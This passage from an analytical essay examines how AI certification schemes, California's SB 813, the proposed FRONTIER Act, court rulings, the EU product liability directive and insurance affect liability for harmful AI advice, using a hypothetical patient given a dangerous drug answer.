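The accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. Companies could include medical errors in their own controls, but they haven't promised to. Illinois's audits apply to developers of the most advanced models, whatever people use them for, so they wouldn't cover a small firm's specialised symptom checker even if it gave worse medical advice than a general assistant.

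SB 813 is the exception, because it lets an IVO assess any risk from an AI system. An IVO could specialise in drug warnings or advice on evictions, and California could recognise it as competent in that area. But a developer with a poor record in that area could decline to hire that IVO.

States could still make such checks compulsory even if the FRONTIER Act passed. Its limits on state audits apply only to catastrophic risks, and it expressly leaves states free to enforce consumer protection law and to protect children from harmful AI. A state could probably require every large assistant to pass an independent test on dangerous drug combinations, for example.

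## What does a certificate do to liability?

A certificate usually gives a firm evidence to show a court, but it rarely stops people from suing. It can also make the certifier a second defendant, and it may affect whether an insurer will cover the firm.

Suppose a certifier has approved an assistant's warnings about dangerous drug combinations. The assistant then tells a woman that a common painkiller is safe with her blood thinner, and she is hospitalised with internal bleeding. Under a safe harbour, the certificate would shield the developer from her lawsuit. Without a safe harbour, the certificate would only be evidence that the developer had been careful. California's legislators tried both approaches while writing SB 813, the state's IVO law.

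### How SB 813 lost its shield

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | What it would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | She almost certainly loses |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | She needs some evidence that it didn't |
| January 2026 | None stated | Ordinary law applies |
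| September 2026 (enacted) | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either side may use the audit |

The March 2025 bill made certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves her case.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, described this as near total immunity. In one example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional. The committee also expected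 certified developers to do little beyond the minimum, and certifiers to compete for clients by lowering that minimum.

Supporters of a safe harbour also had a reasonable case. Certification under SB 813 was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to seek it, and Pillsbury thought the safe harbour would reduce legal uncertainty. The committee replied that buyers' trust might be enough of an incentive, but few buyers of AI advice have shown much interest in certificates so far.

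A better argument for protection is that lawsuits can discourage firms from looking for faults, because the findings may help future plaintiffs. Cheit suspected that the grain elevator committee avoided a numerical dust limit for a similar reason. But legislators could deal with this more narrowly, for example by limiting how plaintiffs can use an audit report. US federal courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. If a firm fixes a product after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the product was defective.

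After the committee's criticism, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as a presumption that the certified developer exercised reasonable care. Companies that merely used the developer's system lost their protection.

This weakened the protection much more than it seems to. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's wording let her overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that contradicted it, so a credible expert witness would probably have been enough. The presumption would also have offered little protection against a strict product liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful its maker was.

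By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. A Senate floor analysis from that month quotes the trade group TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had also opposed the version with the shield, so restoring the shield might not have gained its support.

In July, the bill's author accepted the last amendment, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the bill now treats an audit to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. American courts already do something close to this. A company can usually tell a jury that it followed an industry standard, and the jury can decide that the standard was too low. The Consumer Attorneys of California made this point in 2025 when they argued that the shield was unnecessary.

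The clause could still matter in strict liability cases, where California courts have been wary of evidence about industry practice. But it might not always help the developer, because SB 813's enacted text refers to the fact that an audit "has been performed", not to whether the system passed. If an auditor had warned that the assistant missed interactions with blood thinners, the woman's lawyer would want the jury to hear about it. Under the law, failing to meet a standard also doesn't create liability by itself. None of this will have much effect for a while, since the state agency has until 2028 to publish its requirements.

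### What federal approval does to a lawsuit

US law on medical devices offers much stronger protection, but only to devices that have gone through FDA's most demanding process. A federal statute stops states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from FDA's or add to them. The US Supreme Court has ruled on when a lawsuit under state law would impose such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a woman sue after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the lighter 510(k) route. The court noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full premarket approval, and that the shorter review was about equivalence rather than safety.

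*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. FDA had given it premarket approval. The court ruled eight to one that the approval blocked his claims, because a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be demanding a different device from the one FDA had approved. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking FDA's requirements if state law gives them a matching claim.

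The two rulings are consistent, because an agency that has weighed a device's risks and benefits has already done much of what a jury would do. But the protection depends on a device's legal route to market, which can be a poor guide to how closely anyone examined it. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied *Riegel* to Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart wire and dismissed the patients' claims, although FDA had approved the wire as a modification without a trial in patients. Medtronic settled that year for $268 million. Johnson & Johnson had no such protection for DePuy's ASR hip, which was cleared through the 510(k) route, and in 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. The injuries also differed, so the rulings explain only part of the difference between the settlements.

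The Sprint Fidelis litigation illustrates a risk in any law that protects approved AI systems from liability. If the protection carried over to each new version of an assistant, a developer could keep it after replacing nearly everything the examiners had tested.

General assistants have no such protection, because FDA hasn't approved them. A private certificate, such as one from UL or AIUC, can't provide it either unless a legislature lets it override state liability law.

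### When would a safe harbour make products less safe?

The effect of a safe harbour depends on how strict the certificate is and how much liability the developer would otherwise face. Suppose a developer that does nothing would leave users with $12 million of expected harm. Meeting a certifier's minimum would cost $1 million and reduce that harm to $8 million. A broader safety programme that includes the minimum would cost $4 million and reduce it to $3 million.

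| Developer's total cost, in millions | Do nothing | Certification minimum | Larger programme | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all the harm | $12.0 | $9.0 | $7.0 | Larger programme |
| Same, but a certificate halves its liability | $12.0 | $5.0 | $5.5 | Minimum |
| Developer pays for a fifth of the harm | $2.4 | $2.6 | $4.6 | Do nothing |
| Same, but a certificate halves its liability | $2.4 | $1.8 | $4.3 | Minimum |

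If the developer pays for all the harm it causes, it chooses the larger programme without further incentive, because the extra $3 million of spending prevents $5 million of harm. Once a certificate cuts expected liability by more than 40%, the developer saves less than $3 million by preventing that harm, so the minimum becomes cheaper. Expected harm to users then rises from $3 million to $8 million, which is the outcome the Senate committee feared.

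The lower half of the table shows the opposite effect. If most victims never recover their losses, the developer does nothing without a safe harbour but gets certified with one, which reduces expected harm from $12 million to $8 million. Everyday AI advice is probably closer to this case, because victims often can't trace their losses to an assistant; the woman with internal bleeding, for example, may not remember which app she asked.

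A safe harbour can't improve safety much in those conditions, though. It can offer at most relief from liability, which is worth $2.4 million in this example, so no developer would spend $4 million to get it. A certifier that required the larger programme would have no clients. To get the better result, legislators would have to make the programme compulsory or make it easier for victims to recover their losses.

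### Can an injured person sue the certifier?

American courts have sometimes let people sue the organisation behind a seal. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine owned by Hearst. She slipped on a vinyl floor and said the shoes were dangerously slippery. A California appeals court held that Hearst had, for its own profit, encouraged shoppers to rely on its seal, and so had to take reasonable care before awarding it. But the court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, since it had neither made nor sold the shoes. A certifier in Hearst's position is therefore liable for an unsafe product only if it was careless in awarding the seal.

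In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a negligence claim proceed against UL, which had approved a fire extinguisher that exploded. Such a claim doesn't always require the injured person to have seen the mark, because it can be enough that the manufacturer or someone else relied on the certifier's work.

Both rulings came early and decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the certifier had been careless. They still suggest that the woman with internal bleeding could have a claim if the certifier of the assistant's drug warnings had skipped most of its tests. Her claim would be much weaker if the developer had replaced the model after the tests, or if the certificate covered only the company's management.

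This threat affects the certifier's incentives. In the earlier example of a certifier deciding whether to report a serious fault, a harsh report had an expected cost of $1 million in lost fees, and a lenient one had a 5% chance of exposure. If exposure would cost the certifier $25 million, leniency has an expected cost of $1.25 million, so the certifier does better by reporting honestly. If a law then removed $15 million of that cost by blocking victims' claims, the expected cost of leniency would fall to $500,000, making it cheaper than honesty.

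The PIP breast implant scandal shows how long claims against certifiers can take. PIP had gone bankrupt, so thousands of women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty under the medical devices directive then in force to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. It did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim later that year.

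French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeals court's decision in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after inspectors found the unapproved gel, an appeals court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women.

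Agencies are even harder to sue. In 1973, a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed 123 people. The airline and victims' families argued that the FAA had negligently certified the aircraft. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the law shielded the agency from liability for its decision to rely on spot checks. Private certifiers are therefore more exposed to lawsuits than regulators, which partly makes up for their greater dependence on clients.

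### The FRONTIER Act's shield for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that exposure for the IVOs it licenses. Its sponsors developed it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft included a liability shield for verifiers, and the bill introduced in July 2026 keeps the shield.

Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. Ordinary carelessness and most recklessness wouldn't qualify.

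Victims would also have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had followed the government's rules and guidance couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct. If an AI-assisted attack on a power grid caused $5 billion of damage but injured nobody, the grid's owner couldn't sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately falsified its report.

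Without some protection from liability, few competent organisations would accept the work, and the shortage of verifiers would get worse. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a 0.1% chance each year of facing a $10 billion claim. Its expected annual loss would be $10 million, twice its fee, and it probably couldn't find an insurer to cover the full amount.

That is a better reason to cap an IVO's liability than to remove its liability for carelessness. Congress could, for example, cap claims at several times the IVO's annual fees and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. The bill instead relies mainly on the threat of losing its licence. That would hurt an IVO, but it wouldn't compensate anyone, and an IVO with only one client might have little future business to lose.

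The shield covers only the catastrophic risks in the bill, so it wouldn't affect a lawsuit over ordinary medical advice.

### Is AI advice a product?

The woman's chances against the developer depend partly on whether a court treats the assistant's answer as a product. If it does, she may be able to win by proving that the answer was defective. If the court treats it as a service or an expression of ideas, she will usually have to prove negligence, and the developer may argue that free speech protects the answer.

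Older cases differ on whether published information is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate a poisonous species. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished the encyclopedia from aviation charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. An AI assistant resembles a chart in some ways when it checks a list of medicines, but is more like a book when it discusses the history of medicine.

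The first important ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, whose app offers conversations with artificial characters, proceed. Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

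That distinction would affect how the woman argued her case. A claim that the assistant said something false looks like a claim about ideas. She would do better to argue that the developer should have built in a check for dangerous combinations, and a certificate showing that other assistants had such a check could help her.

Several other families have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused the product. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Her case could show whether a developer owes a legal duty to people who never used its assistant. These private suits are separate from the states' consumer protection cases against OpenAI.

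OpenAI won a case about a less serious harm in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge dismissed Walters's defamation claim, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the story. The judge also cited testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing mistakes. A good independent standard would have given the court a better basis for judging OpenAI than a comparison with its competitors.

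Businesses that use AI can be liable as well. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's *AB 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, rules out a similar argument by stopping defendants from claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that someone else was also at fault.

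### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has answered part of the question in its new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to escape this liability.

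The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for faults it introduces in a later update.

Under these rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, but meeting the requirement doesn't create a presumption that the product was safe. Manufacturers have a defence if the law required the feature that caused the harm, but the terms of a voluntary certificate aren't legal requirements. The EU's approach therefore avoids the problem of developers stopping at the minimum, although it gives them less reason to seek a certificate.

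It is still unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the mistake was in the information and not in the printed paper. The new directive's introductory text also states that information is not a product. A developer could argue that its assistant's answer is information too, but this argument is weaker than the newspaper's because the software itself generates the answer.

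Financial and legal advice mostly falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury, property damage and lost data. Someone who moves a pension on an assistant's advice and loses half of it has suffered none of these. That person would have to rely on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Insurers as judges of certificates

Liability gives insurers a reason to care how safe an assistant is, as fires once gave them a reason to support UL. An insurer could charge less for a certified assistant or refuse to cover an uncertified one. The policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents, for example, depends on AIUC-1 certification. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a different policy that covers losses from an AI tool that performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool first, so a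 small decline in accuracy doesn't automatically lead to a payment.

Other insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest one to a business's general liability policy won't pay for injuries or property damage caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. A small clinic that uses an AI assistant may therefore wrongly believe its insurance covers harm the assistant causes.

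Large developers also have trouble finding enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be small compared with the damage from a successful attack on a power grid.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers can suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about ten. If all the clinics use the same model and a faulty update affects them together, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer. A certificate would help most if it showed that the developer could detect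 and reverse a bad update quickly.

Insurers also don't yet have enough claims to know which certificates reduce harm. If 5% of uncertified firms and 2.5% of certified ones had a claim each year, an insurer would need roughly 900 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. With 100 of each, it would need about nine years of data, and the models would have changed many times by then. Until insurers have enough data to show that certified firms cause less harm, any discount for a certificate reflects their judgement of the tests.

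### Does liability protection change how safe products are?

There is no good evidence yet on how certificates and liability rules together affect the safety of AI advice. SB 813's clause hasn't been tested, the AI insurance market is new, and most private suits have settled or are unfinished. Researchers would need to compare the harm from similar assistants with and without certificates, but nobody collects that information.

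The closest American precedent for SB 813's original shield is an Ohio law. Since 2018, it has given businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard an affirmative defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. The law shows that legislators can tie a defence to privately written standards. It is still unclear whether doing so prevents breaches, partly because companies that adopt such standards may have been more careful already.

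Evidence from other products suggests that more liability does not always mean more safety. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% for these aircraft. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful, for example by flying less at night and retiring old planes.

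Pilots are trained to judge those risks and are usually on board when something goes wrong. Someone asking an assistant about two medicines can't inspect the model or tell a good answer from a bad one, so losing the right to sue would leave them much less able to protect themselves. The aircraft law also covered old designs whose manufacturers could no longer change much, whereas an AI developer can fix a fault in every copy of its assistant within hours.
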